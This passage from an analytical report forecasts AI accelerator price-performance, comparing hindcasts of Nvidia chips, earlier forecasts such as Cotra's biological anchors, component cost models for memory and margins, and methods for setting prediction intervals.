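This section tests five models: no change, a regression on time, a random walk with drift, Wright's law and step-and-wait. The step-and-wait model is simplified. It forecasts from the average jump and average wait among earlier Nvidia chips, and omits the information from other technologies that Sood and colleagues used.

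The Wright's law test assumes, as in the last section, that spending grew 50% a year before 2023, which gives an exponent of 0.96 with the shipping dates used here. As in the earlier tests of Wright's law, the model uses actual figures for the period after each forecast date, in this case for spending. It makes no forecasts from 2020 because Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022.

The table gives each forecast as a multiple of the actual result, so 1.00 is perfect.

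| Forecast | No change | Regression | Random walk | Step-and-wait | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, from the A100 | 0.81 | 3.69 | 3.49 | 2.61 | |
| GB200, from the A100 | 0.38 | 5.34 | 5.22 | 3.90 | |
| GB200, from the H100 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 2.32 |
| GB300, from the H100 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.46 |
| GB300, from the GB200 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Typical error, all five | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | |
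| Typical error, last three | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The typical error is the average size of the logarithmic errors, converted back to a factor. Over all five forecasts, the models have nearly the same typical error, a factor of about two. Forecasting no change does as well as the random walk, even though price-performance rose 37-fold over the whole period, because the steep early trend caused large errors in the other models' forecasts.

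The random walk does extremely well in the last three forecasts, partly by luck. By the end of 2022, its estimated growth rate was the average of two very good steps and one very poor one, and that average happened to match the growth that followed.

Wright's law again overestimated the effect of the surge. Its forecasts from the H100 are more than twice the actual scores. Its forecast of the GB300 from the GB200 is almost exact, partly because the refitted exponent had dropped to 0.77 and partly because the forecast covered only half a year.

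Scoring forecasts on the day a new chip ships puts the no-change and step-and-wait models at a disadvantage. Step-and-wait predicted that the H100's successor would ship after 2.2 years, but it shipped after two, so the score didn't reflect how nearly right the model was about the jump. Given the release date, its GB200 forecast would have been only 9% too high. But just before the GB200 shipped, the best Nvidia chip was still the H100 at about 0.90, and the random walk's forecast was too high by a factor of almost two. A fuller test would also score the models at fixed dates between releases.

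### How little six chips can prove

The five forecasts overlap and contain only three new observations. Both forecasts from the A100 include the same expensive H100, and both GB300 forecasts end at the same uncertain price. Without the forecast of the GB200 from the A100, the typical errors become 1.8 for no change, 1.7 for step-and-wait, 1.6 for regression and 1.4 for the random walk. Because dropping one forecast changes the ranking this much, the ranking is weak evidence about which model forecasts best.

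Six chips are too few to estimate even the growth rate precisely. If the yearly changes behave like a random walk with normally distributed shocks, the 90% confidence interval for average growth runs from about 15% to 94% a year. Price-performance doubles every five years at the low end of that range and in just over one year at the high end.

Adding more Nvidia chips would help less than their number suggests, because chips with the same architecture share most of their design. The 102 GPUs in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* belong to only 12 architectures. More chips from each architecture would give a better estimate of each generation's average, but there would still be few generations to forecast.

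All six chips also come from Nvidia, so the test can't separate technological progress from the company's pricing. By Epoch AI's estimates for early 2024, AMD's MI300X had about a third more computing power than an H100 and cost $12,500. That gives it a score of about 2.6, compared with 0.89 for the H100. The 2020 trend forecast 5.0 for the start of 2024, which is 5.6 times the H100's score but only 1.9 times the MI300X's. Buyers still mostly chose Nvidia, which sold 550,000 H100s and H200s that quarter, while AMD sold roughly 34,000 MI300Xs.

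The most recent large step is also in some doubt. IFP, a US think tank, argues that clusters of advanced Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, are highly competitive with Blackwell clusters on price-performance. If that is right for a buyer's workload, much of the 2.2-fold gain from the H100 to the GB200, which is based on chip specifications, would not appear in practice.

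### Earlier published forecasts

Forecasts published before the outcome have a big advantage over hindcasts because nobody could adjust them afterwards. Few used the same measure, so scoring them takes some care.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the price of the cheapest FP32 computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That means price-performance was growing by 15% to 26% a year, much more slowly than in the previous quarter of a century, when the paper says it rose tenfold every four years. Over the seven years from the V100 to the GB200, the estimated rate would produce a gain of 2.7-fold to 5-fold. FP32 performance per dollar on those chips rose about 2.4-fold, slightly less than forecast. TPP per dollar rose almost 8-fold, so the estimate would have been much too pessimistic as a forecast for AI training. The comparison isn't exact, since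 AI Impacts tracked the cheapest hardware and not data-centre chips.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is probably the best-known forecast that depends on hardware prices. It estimated when the computation needed to train transformative AI would become affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025.

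Cotra's predicted rate of improvement was close to the actual one. It implies a fourfold gain in price-performance from 2020 to 2025, compared with 3.5-fold for Nvidia's best chips. Her estimate of the level of price-performance was two to five times too low. At a third of peak speed, roughly the utilisation she assumed, the earlier example of an H100 bought for $26,000 and used for four years gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per 2020 dollar, and the rental example gives about 0.75 × 10¹⁸. In 2022 she raised her estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, which turned out to be two to five times too high.

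Over long horizons, a wrong starting level matters less than a wrong growth rate. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a fivefold error in the starting level shifts a forecast by about six years at any horizon, while the error from a wrong growth rate grows with the horizon.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also finds that Cotra was close on hardware prices, and attributes the forecast's late dates mainly to algorithms. Cotra expected algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while the article's comparison estimate is 200%. The article also quotes researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model treated the halving time as a single number instead of a range. Her central value was good, but nobody could have known that in 2020, and the forecast should have reflected that uncertainty.

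The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic about hardware. They forecast the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts their answers into Cotra's terms. Their median answers imply that the price halves every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, which means computing speed per dollar grows 18% a year. Even the most aggressive version implies that the price takes 2.6 years to halve. Recent growth has been much faster, but their figure is an average over 26 years and could still prove correct if progress slows later.

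### A forecast with physical limits

Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried something different in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022. Instead of extending a performance trend indefinitely, they modelled what drives it and asked when the drivers would run out. From 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they estimated:

log₁₀(FP32 operations per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

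Process size is the figure in nanometres that a manufacturer uses to name a chip generation, and it roughly follows the size of the transistors. Doubling the number of cores raises performance by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. The equation explains 95% of the variation in performance among those GPUs.

They then extended the trends in both variables until each reached a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at a size drawn from a range that starts near 0.7 nanometres, not much more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores become too small to work well. Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The simulations show performance levelling off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second.

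It is too early to judge the predicted plateau, but the forecast has been reasonable so far. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model, the performance of top GPUs doubles every 2.69 years. Starting from the H100, that gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FP32 operations per second by the end of 2024, and the GB200 reached about 0.9 × 10¹⁴. This is weak support for their reasoning about physical limits, since Nvidia was focusing on tensor cores, which the model leaves out. In 16-bit tensor arithmetic, the GB200 already does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than the model's upper limit for FP32. The model also ignores gains from stacking circuits in three dimensions. It may therefore be right about FP32 but of little use for forecasting AI computation.

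*Predicting GPU Performance* doesn't forecast price-performance either. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, its authors explain that they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would develop. The H100 illustrates this difficulty.

The paper's one rough conversion to operations per dollar is wrong. It puts the limit at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. But a chip doing 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 10²² operations in total over three years, so the calculation seems to leave out the division by the chip's price. For a $10,000 chip, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, a range today's chips already reach with 16-bit tensor arithmetic.

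### Current forecasts

Few forecasts from 2025 and 2026 seem to predict accelerator price-performance explicitly. Most either include hardware progress as one input to a larger model or forecast total computation, which also depends on spending.

*GATE* is in the first group. Its ceiling is five orders of magnitude above its starting point, so its long-range results depend on an assumption about physical limits that cannot be tested with data on current chips. John Crox's 2025 review of a successor to Cotra's model, described in Astral Codex Ten, updates the inputs using Epoch AI's data and projections. With these inputs, computation for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so the model forecasts artificial general intelligence earlier, in 2030. The 3.6-fold figure combines spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs, so it could be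 accurate even if the price assumption were poor.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI has over $15 billion worth of computing hardware and that this total is growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to planning and construction, which would delay the cluster to around 2035. These figures don't measure prices directly, but slower growth in purchases would lower a Wright's law forecast of price-performance.

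The models in the hindcast can also make forecasts that anyone can check later. These are their scores for Nvidia's best chip in mid-2027, on the same scale, on which the GB300 scores 2.3:

| Model | Forecast for mid-2027 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.3 | The GB300 remains the best value |
| Regression | 4.7 | Scores return to the line through all six chips |
| Step-and-wait | 4.7 | One more jump of average size |
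| Random walk | 5.1 | Growth continues at 49% a year |
| Wright's law | 5.8 | Spending keeps growing 63% a year |

Except for the no-change forecast, the forecasts are so close that uncertainty about the price of a single chip could hide the differences between them. Even if yearly spending stayed flat at its 2025 level, Wright's law would forecast 4.6, because two more years of purchases at that level would more than double the cumulative total from its mid-2025 level. Data from mid-2027 could show whether progress has stalled, but only a longer and sharper change in production will show whether time or production is the better basis for a forecast.

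## Forecasting the components of cost and performance separately

All the forecasts for mid-2027 extend a single series. A forecaster can instead split the total into parts, forecast each part from its own history, and recombine the results. This helps most when the parts have different trends, because the total then has no constant trend to extend.

### How a constant part creates a floor

Suppose one part of a product's cost falls at a steady rate and the other never changes:

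cost in year t = A × e^(−at) + B

A is the falling part in year 0, a is its yearly logarithmic fall, and B is the constant part. As the first term shrinks towards zero, the total approaches a floor of B. The total's own rate of decline at any moment is

a × (falling part's share of the total)

and that share gets smaller every year.

The same thing happens under Wright's law, where the total's learning rate equals the falling part's learning rate multiplied by that part's share of the total cost. If a product costs $100, of which $80 has a learning rate of 20% and $20 is constant, the next doubling of cumulative production cuts the total by 16%. Once the falling part is down to $20, a doubling cuts the total by only 10%. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that its trend had broken, even though the falling part still had a learning rate of 20% and the other part was still constant.

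If both parts fall at different rates, there is no floor, but the total's rate of decline gradually approaches that of the slower part.

### Solar and wind power

Lennart Baumgärtner and Doyne Farmer used this method to forecast the cost of solar and onshore wind power in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*. They split the cost of electricity into the costs of building, financing and running a plant, relative to how much electricity it generates. They then split the building cost into the main equipment (solar modules or wind turbines) and everything else, such as installation and permits.

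For solar, both parts of the building cost fell by about 12% a year. If that continues, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wind turbines got about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm didn't fall. If those trends continue, wind electricity will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off at about $35. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, but Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install.

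They tested their models by fitting them to five-year windows and comparing the forecasts with later costs. The turbine forecasts were somewhat too high, but chance could explain the error. The most important test here compared the component model with simpler models of total cost, but there was too little data to show a statistically significant difference. The main evidence for the wind floor is therefore decades of flat installation costs, and hindcasts haven't shown that including it improves forecasts.

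Baumgärtner and Farmer also warn against overfitting. They argue that with limited data, errors in estimating parameters usually do more harm than leaving something out of the model. In their hindcasts of solar installation costs, giving each country its own learning rate produced worse forecasts than using one rate for all. Costs in the 42 countries moved together so closely that their records held only about as much information as five independent ones.

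### What an accelerator costs to make

The first split for accelerators is between performance and price. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. Over nine years, performance grew 80% a year and price grew 21% a year. All of the improvement in price-performance came from performance gains, which rising prices partly offset.

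The price can be split further:

price = (logic + memory + packaging + other parts) / (1 − gross margin)

The gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates these parts for a Blackwell GPU:

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the chips together | $1,100 | 17% |
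| Chips lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies, which do the computing | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts | $500 | 8% |

Epoch AI assumes that a silicon wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of its dies work. A wafer has room for roughly 64 logic dies of the size used in a B200, so about 38 are usable, and the two in each B200 together cost only about $900. The packaging loss is the least certain figure, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

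At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia's gross margin on the chip is around 80%. The production estimate leaves out research and development, and Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the servers and racks that bring in most of its Blackwell revenue. Even so, the margin is the largest part of the price. If a $35,000 chip cost nothing to make and Nvidia kept the same dollar profit, the price would fall by only 18%.

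Cutting the margin from 80% to 50% would lower the price by 60% and raise price-performance 2.5-fold, equal to 2.3 years of growth at 49% a year. But gains like this are limited, because a seller can't keep cutting its margin once it reaches zero. Margins depend on competition and have no natural trend to extend, so it's better to give a few scenarios for them.

### Memory and wafer prices

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

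Memory prices are also hard to forecast. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) expected HBM contract prices to fall in 2026 because suppliers were competing harder and buyers had healthy stocks. But in June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecast that contract prices would be several times higher in 2027. In the meantime, ordinary memory had become scarce and very profitable, so manufacturers had less reason to make HBM unless its price rose too.

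Other HBM price forecasts for 2027 vary widely. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites analysts who expect prices to rise by more than 50% and a UBS forecast of a 79% rise. Han's *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (2026) reports that they could more than double.

Epoch AI's B200 estimate assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte for HBM3E, the memory in that chip. According to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, industry sources told the investment bank Cantor that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia about $32 per gigabyte for the next generation, HBM4. HBM4 is faster, so part of the higher price pays for bandwidth, which TPP doesn't count.

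If the B200's memory cost $32 per gigabyte, its production cost would rise from $6,400 to about $10,500, including memory lost in packaging. The effect on the price depends on Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia added only the extra cost to the price, a $35,000 chip would cost 12% more. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would rise by almost two-thirds, to about $57,000. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027. That is much closer to the 12% increase, although servers contain many other parts.

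Wafer prices matter far less. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports planned increases of 5% to 10% for advanced chips in 2027, plus a premium of 10% to 15% on extra capacity for high-performance computing. A full 25% increase would add less than $300 to the cost of a B200, or under 1% of its selling price.

Designers also respond to prices and shortages. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering shorter memory stacks for its Rubin Ultra chip, which would let it ship more chips from the same memory supply. A forecast that multiplies a fixed amount of memory by a rising price could therefore overestimate the cost per chip. But the forecast would also leave out any loss of quality, since a chip with less memory may do less useful work at the same TPP.

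### Where past performance gains came from

Total cost is the sum of its components, whereas performance is the product of its sources. If one source of performance stops improving, it doesn't limit how far the others can raise performance, but the overall drift falls by the amount that source had contributed.

Nvidia has published an account of these sources. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, reports a talk by Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, on how the performance of a single GPU running AI models rose 1,000-fold in a decade. Dally attributed a 16-fold gain to simpler number formats, 12.5-fold to more complex instructions, 2.5-fold to smaller transistors and twofold to sparsity, which means skipping some of the zeros in a model's calculations. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the account to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, from the K20X to the B200:

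| Source | Gain | Share of total drift | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-fold | 41% | At most two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold | 30% | About 16% |
| Smaller transistors | 3-fold | 13% | Some, but progress is slow |
| Sparsity | 2-fold | 8% | Depends on how many zeros models can tolerate |
| Die area | 2-fold | 8% | Only by paying for more silicon |

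The two largest sources of improvement are the closest to running out. Designers have already halved the width of numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, and each halving makes it harder to keep a model accurate.

Complex instructions helped because a processor spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction. For a single multiply-and-add, Dally puts this overhead at 2,000% of the energy used by the arithmetic. Tensor cores do a whole block of multiplications per instruction, which cuts the overhead to as little as 16%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would let a chip do at most 16% more arithmetic with the same energy.

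Die area has also reached a limit, since each of the B200's two dies is about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. Nvidia can join more dies together, but this also increases the cost of silicon and packaging, so it raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

Smaller transistors can still contribute, but a threefold gain in 12 years is only about 10% a year. If number formats and complex instructions stopped contributing and the other three sources kept their old pace, performance would grow 23% a year, instead of doubling every year as it did over the 12 years.

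That comparison exaggerates the slowdown in price-performance measured by TPP, which adjusts for the length of the numbers. Dividing the 5,000-fold gain by eight, to account for the change from 32 bits to 4, leaves growth of about 70% a year. But shorter formats also raised TPP somewhat. Dally credits them with a 32-fold gain from an eightfold reduction in width, partly because the circuits that multiply short numbers are disproportionately small.

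Dally expects roughly another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take just under four years. Dally has an obvious interest in being optimistic about Nvidia's chips, but also knows more than most people about what its engineers are working on.

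A list of known sources of gains can easily make a forecast too pessimistic, because a forecaster can see which old ideas are running out but not which new ones will replace them. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast with physical limits made this mistake by leaving out tensor cores. A list like Dally's is good evidence that the old mix of gains can't continue, but much weaker evidence that total improvement will slow by a particular amount.

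### A worked example over five years

A B200 costs $6,400 to make. Memory, including what is lost in packaging, accounts for about $3,700 of that, and everything else accounts for about $2,700. The goal is to forecast how much it will cost in five years to make hardware with the performance of one B200.

We can assume that the cost of all components except memory falls by 33% a year per unit of performance, in line with the recent price-performance trend. A constant cost per unit of performance is a pessimistic but reasonable first assumption for memory. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory and about 2.5 times its 16-bit throughput, so memory per unit of performance has hardly changed. The cost of that memory therefore falls only if memory gets cheaper per gigabyte.

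| Year | Memory | Everything else | Total | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,700 | $2,700 | $6,400 | |
| 1 | $3,700 | $1,812 | $5,512 | 14% |
| 2 | $3,700 | $1,216 | $4,916 | 11% |
| 3 | $3,700 | $816 | $4,516 | 8% |
| 4 | $3,700 | $548 | $4,248 | 6% |
| 5 | $3,700 | $368 | $4,068 | 4% |

A forecaster who saw only the total costs for years 0 to 2 would calculate a decline of about 12% a year. Extending that rate gives $3,310 in year 5, which is 19% too low. By year 10, the forecast would be less than half the true cost.

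The result depends mostly on what happens to memory:

| Memory cost per unit of performance | Total in year 5 | Performance per dollar of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 36% a year | $766 | 8.4 times today's |
| Falls 20% a year | $1,580 | 4.1 times |
| Stays constant | $4,068 | 1.6 times |
| Doubles in the first year, then stays constant | $7,768 | 0.8 times |

The first row uses the historical trend for DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, from Lafond and colleagues' data. If memory returned to that trend, accelerators would resemble solar power, where the costs of the two parts fall at similar rates and there is little reason to forecast them separately. If memory stayed expensive, accelerators would resemble wind power. Today's shortage probably won't last five years, so the constant-cost case looks too pessimistic as a central forecast, but a full return to the old trend isn't assured.

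Buyers' price-performance improves by the same factors only if the percentage margin stays constant. If memory costs stayed flat but the margin fell from 80% to 50%, price-performance would rise 3.9-fold in five years, compared with 7.3-fold under the 49% trend.

### When splitting is worth it

The main objection to component models is that each extra part adds something to estimate. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested this by simulating costs for two parts, fitting one model to the total and another to the parts, and forecasting 15 years ahead. They repeated this 5,000 times. When both parts fell at the same rate, the model of the total did slightly better with fewer than about 25 data points, and the difference disappeared with more data. When one part fell and the other stayed roughly constant, the component model did better even with few data points.

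The simulation is somewhat favourable to splitting because each part kept the same kind of trend throughout. A real forecaster has to judge whether a part that has been flat will stay flat, and memory prices show how quickly that judgement can go wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much there is to gain. Suppose a forecaster knows the total's current rate of decline exactly and extends it for τ years. Because the parts have different trends, the forecast will be too low by about

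½ × s × (1 − s) × d² × τ²

in logarithms, where s is one part's share of the total and d is the difference between the two drifts. With equal shares and a difference of 0.05, the error after five years is less than 1%. With a difference of 0.4, as in the worked example, it is a factor of about 1.5. For comparison, if yearly volatility is 0.2 and the forecaster has ten yearly changes, the uncertainty in a single estimated drift typically causes an error of about 37% over five years. Small differences in trend are therefore not worth modelling, but large ones are, especially over long horizons.

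For accelerators, it makes sense to forecast memory costs separately from other production costs and treat the margin as a scenario assumption. Separating logic from packaging would add little, because together they account for less than a third of component spending and neither has a long historical record. Epoch AI's component shares cover only eight quarters, so the memory trend should come from longer DRAM records, adjusted for contracts that suppliers have already signed.

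The components also affect one another. Strong demand for AI can raise both memory prices and Nvidia's margin, while expensive memory can lead designers to use less of it. Forecasting each component independently could get the total wrong even if each trend were reasonable on its own.

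## Setting the width of the forecast

If accelerator price-performance keeps growing at the rate of the past nine years, a dollar will buy about seven times as much computation in five years. Compounding the published uncertainty range for the growth rate gives a forecast range that is much too narrow. For example, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for yearly growth is 36% to 66%, which compounds to a gain of between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold over five years.

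### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, in this case average growth from 2023 to 2025. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value, so it also has to allow for whatever happens after 2025.

freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a forecast: random shocks, imprecise parameter estimates, uncertainty about settings such as the number of terms in the model, the chance that the model was wrong about the past, and the chance that it will stop being right. A confidence interval usually covers only the imprecise estimates. A prediction interval should ideally cover all five.

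Most prediction intervals are too narrow. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, reports a test of exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that gives recent data more weight. Its 95% intervals may have contained the outcome as little as 71% to 87% of the time. The usual formulas account for random shocks but almost no other source of uncertainty. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) similarly explains that models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest.

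The random walk with drift is one of the few models with a simple formula that covers both future shocks and uncertainty about the drift. The forecaster still has to choose the right software function, because Hyndsight points out that one function in a popular statistics package includes the uncertainty about the drift, while another fits the same model but ignores it.

### How forecast error grows

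Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift of their random walk from m yearly changes in log cost, whose standard deviation is the volatility, K. The error of a forecast h years ahead is

error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + (sum of the next h shocks)

The expected squared error has the same two parts as in the earlier comparison with Wright's law. Future shocks contribute hK², and the mistake in the drift, which has variance K²/m, contributes h²K²/m:

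expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

Future shocks matter more than uncertainty about the drift at short horizons and less at long ones. The two contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the period the data cover. With nine yearly changes and a five-year horizon, the shocks contribute 5 and uncertainty about the drift contributes 2.8, for a total of 7.8.

This formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but a good year for a technology tends to follow another good year. Some of this pattern comes from recording costs as yearly averages. If a seller cuts its price on 1 July, the average falls by half the cut that year and by the other half the next year, so one price cut affects two yearly changes.

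Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ (theta) of the previous year's shock. The expected squared error becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They set θ to 0.63, which gives neighbouring yearly changes a correlation of 0.45. With nine changes and a five-year horizon, this raises the multiplier on K² from 7.8 to 13.1. For long records and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate the correction by multiplying the uncorrected squared error by (1+θ)²/(1+θ²), which is about 1.9 here.

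The last correction allows for error in the estimate of K. A few yearly changes can be similar by chance, so a forecaster who treats the estimated K as exact will sometimes be far too confident. The Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom accounts for this error by having fatter tails than the normal distribution. With nine changes, a 90% interval extends 1.86 standard errors either side of the forecast, instead of the normal distribution's 1.645.

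### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested these formulas on 53 technologies, using five yearly changes for each fit. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided every error by the technology's recent volatility, as in the comparison on 51 technologies.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the uncorrected formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. With θ set to 0.63, the predicted and actual errors agreed well at almost every horizon.

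Because the forecasts overlap, an ordinary significance test would have been misleading. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated 10,000 artificial versions of the whole dataset, made the same hindcasts on each, and measured how far the errors deviated from the Student distribution. With θ at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the artificial datasets deviated more than the real one, depending on the measure of distance, so the real errors were not unusual. With θ at 0.25, at most about 1% deviated more.

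Theta is the least convincing part of the method. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it directly from each technology's record, the average was only about 0.25. They got 0.63 by choosing the value that best matched the forecast errors, then judged it against the same errors. One adjustable number is unlikely to fit thousands of errors at 20 horizons by chance, so the resulting widths are believable. But 0.63 probably also compensates for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. Lafond and colleagues later used 0.23 for their time-trend forecast of solar prices.

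The forecasts showed no significant bias at horizons up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. So a forecast of accelerator prices for 2040 should probably lean a little towards slower progress.

Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 yearly changes to 16. If drifts had been shifting quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

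Like the other comparisons, this test is somewhat too easy because it favours technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. The sample does include some technologies whose trends changed, so the measured errors include the effects of ordinary breaks, but a forecaster who suspects that a trend is currently breaking needs an even wider interval.

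### Fast technologies are less predictable

The volatility K differs enormously between technologies, and it rises with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

The line explains 87% of the variation in K. Japanese beer got cheaper at a logarithmic rate of 0.03 a year with a K of 0.05. Solar panels had a rate of 0.10 and a K of 0.15, and DNA sequencing had a rate of 0.84 and a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

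Rapid progress is a reason to widen a forecast. Transistors had a volatility (K) of 0.24, ten times that of American milk, although people often treat steep trends such as Moore's law as unusually dependable.

### A five-year interval for accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's best chip improved 37-fold in nine years, a drift of 0.40 a year. At that rate, the median gain over five years is 7.4-fold. The straight line gives a volatility, K, of 0.32 for a technology improving this fast. The table shows how the 90% interval for the gain widens as each source of error is added, with intervals at half that volatility for comparison.

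| Sources of error included | K = 0.32 | K = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 2.3 to 25 | 4.1 to 13 |
| And uncertainty about the drift | 1.7 to 33 | 3.6 to 15 |
| And correlation between years (θ = 0.63) | 1.1 to 51 | 2.9 to 19 |
| And uncertainty about K (Student) | 0.8 to 66 | 2.5 to 22 |

Suppose a training run costs $100 million in hardware today. The median forecast for the same computation in five years is about $13 million. The 90% interval runs from $1.5 million to $120 million with the higher volatility, and from about $5 million to $40 million with the lower one.

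The result depends much less on θ than on K. Setting θ to 0.23 instead of 0.63 narrows the wider interval only to between 1.1 and 52.

Compounding the confidence interval gave a range of 4.7 to 12.6, which is narrower than even the first row of the table, mainly because it leaves out future shocks. It also understates the uncertainty about the drift, because neighbouring quarters overlap heavily. If price-performance follows a random walk with a K of 0.32, less than three years of data can only narrow average growth to between about 8% and 106% a year. The range from 4.7 to 12.6 would then contain the actual five-year gain only about 32% of the time. With a K of 0.16, that rises to about 58%, still well short of 90%.

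Even if the forecaster had enough historical data to know the drift and K exactly, the higher volatility would still give an interval of 1.5 to 36, because no one can predict the next five years' shocks from past data.

Shortening the horizon helps much more:

| Years ahead | Median gain | 90% interval, K = 0.32 | 90% interval, K = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 6.9 | 1.3 to 3.9 |
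| 5 | 7.4 | 0.8 to 66 | 2.5 to 22 |
| 10 | 55 | 1.4 to 2,200 | 9 to 340 |

With the higher volatility, the ten-year interval extends from near-stagnation to growth of more than 100% a year. Anyone using a model that needs hardware prices ten years out should run it across that range and treat only the conclusions that hold at both ends as firm.

### Which volatility to use

The choice between 0.32 and 0.16 matters more than any other step, and the evidence mostly favours the higher figure.

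| Source of the estimate | K |
|---|---|
| Straight line across 53 technologies | 0.32 |
| Curved version of the same relation | 0.26 |
| Transistors | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.32 |
| DRAM | 0.38 |
| Nvidia's best chips, 2016 to 2025 | 0.37 |
| The same chips without the P100 | 0.27 |
| Yearly averages of chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 0.31 |
| Quarterly averages of chips sold, scaled up to a year | 0.19 |

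Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve to the relation between speed and volatility, which gives a volatility of 0.26 for accelerators. The straight line may be too steep for fast-improving technologies because DNA sequencing, by far the fastest and most volatile technology in the set, pulls it upwards. For transistors, the line predicts 0.40, but the actual figure is 0.24.

Short records can make K very unstable. In Farmer and Lafond's data, laser diodes have a K of 0.29 over 13 years. Lafond and colleagues used one year less of data and got 0.20.

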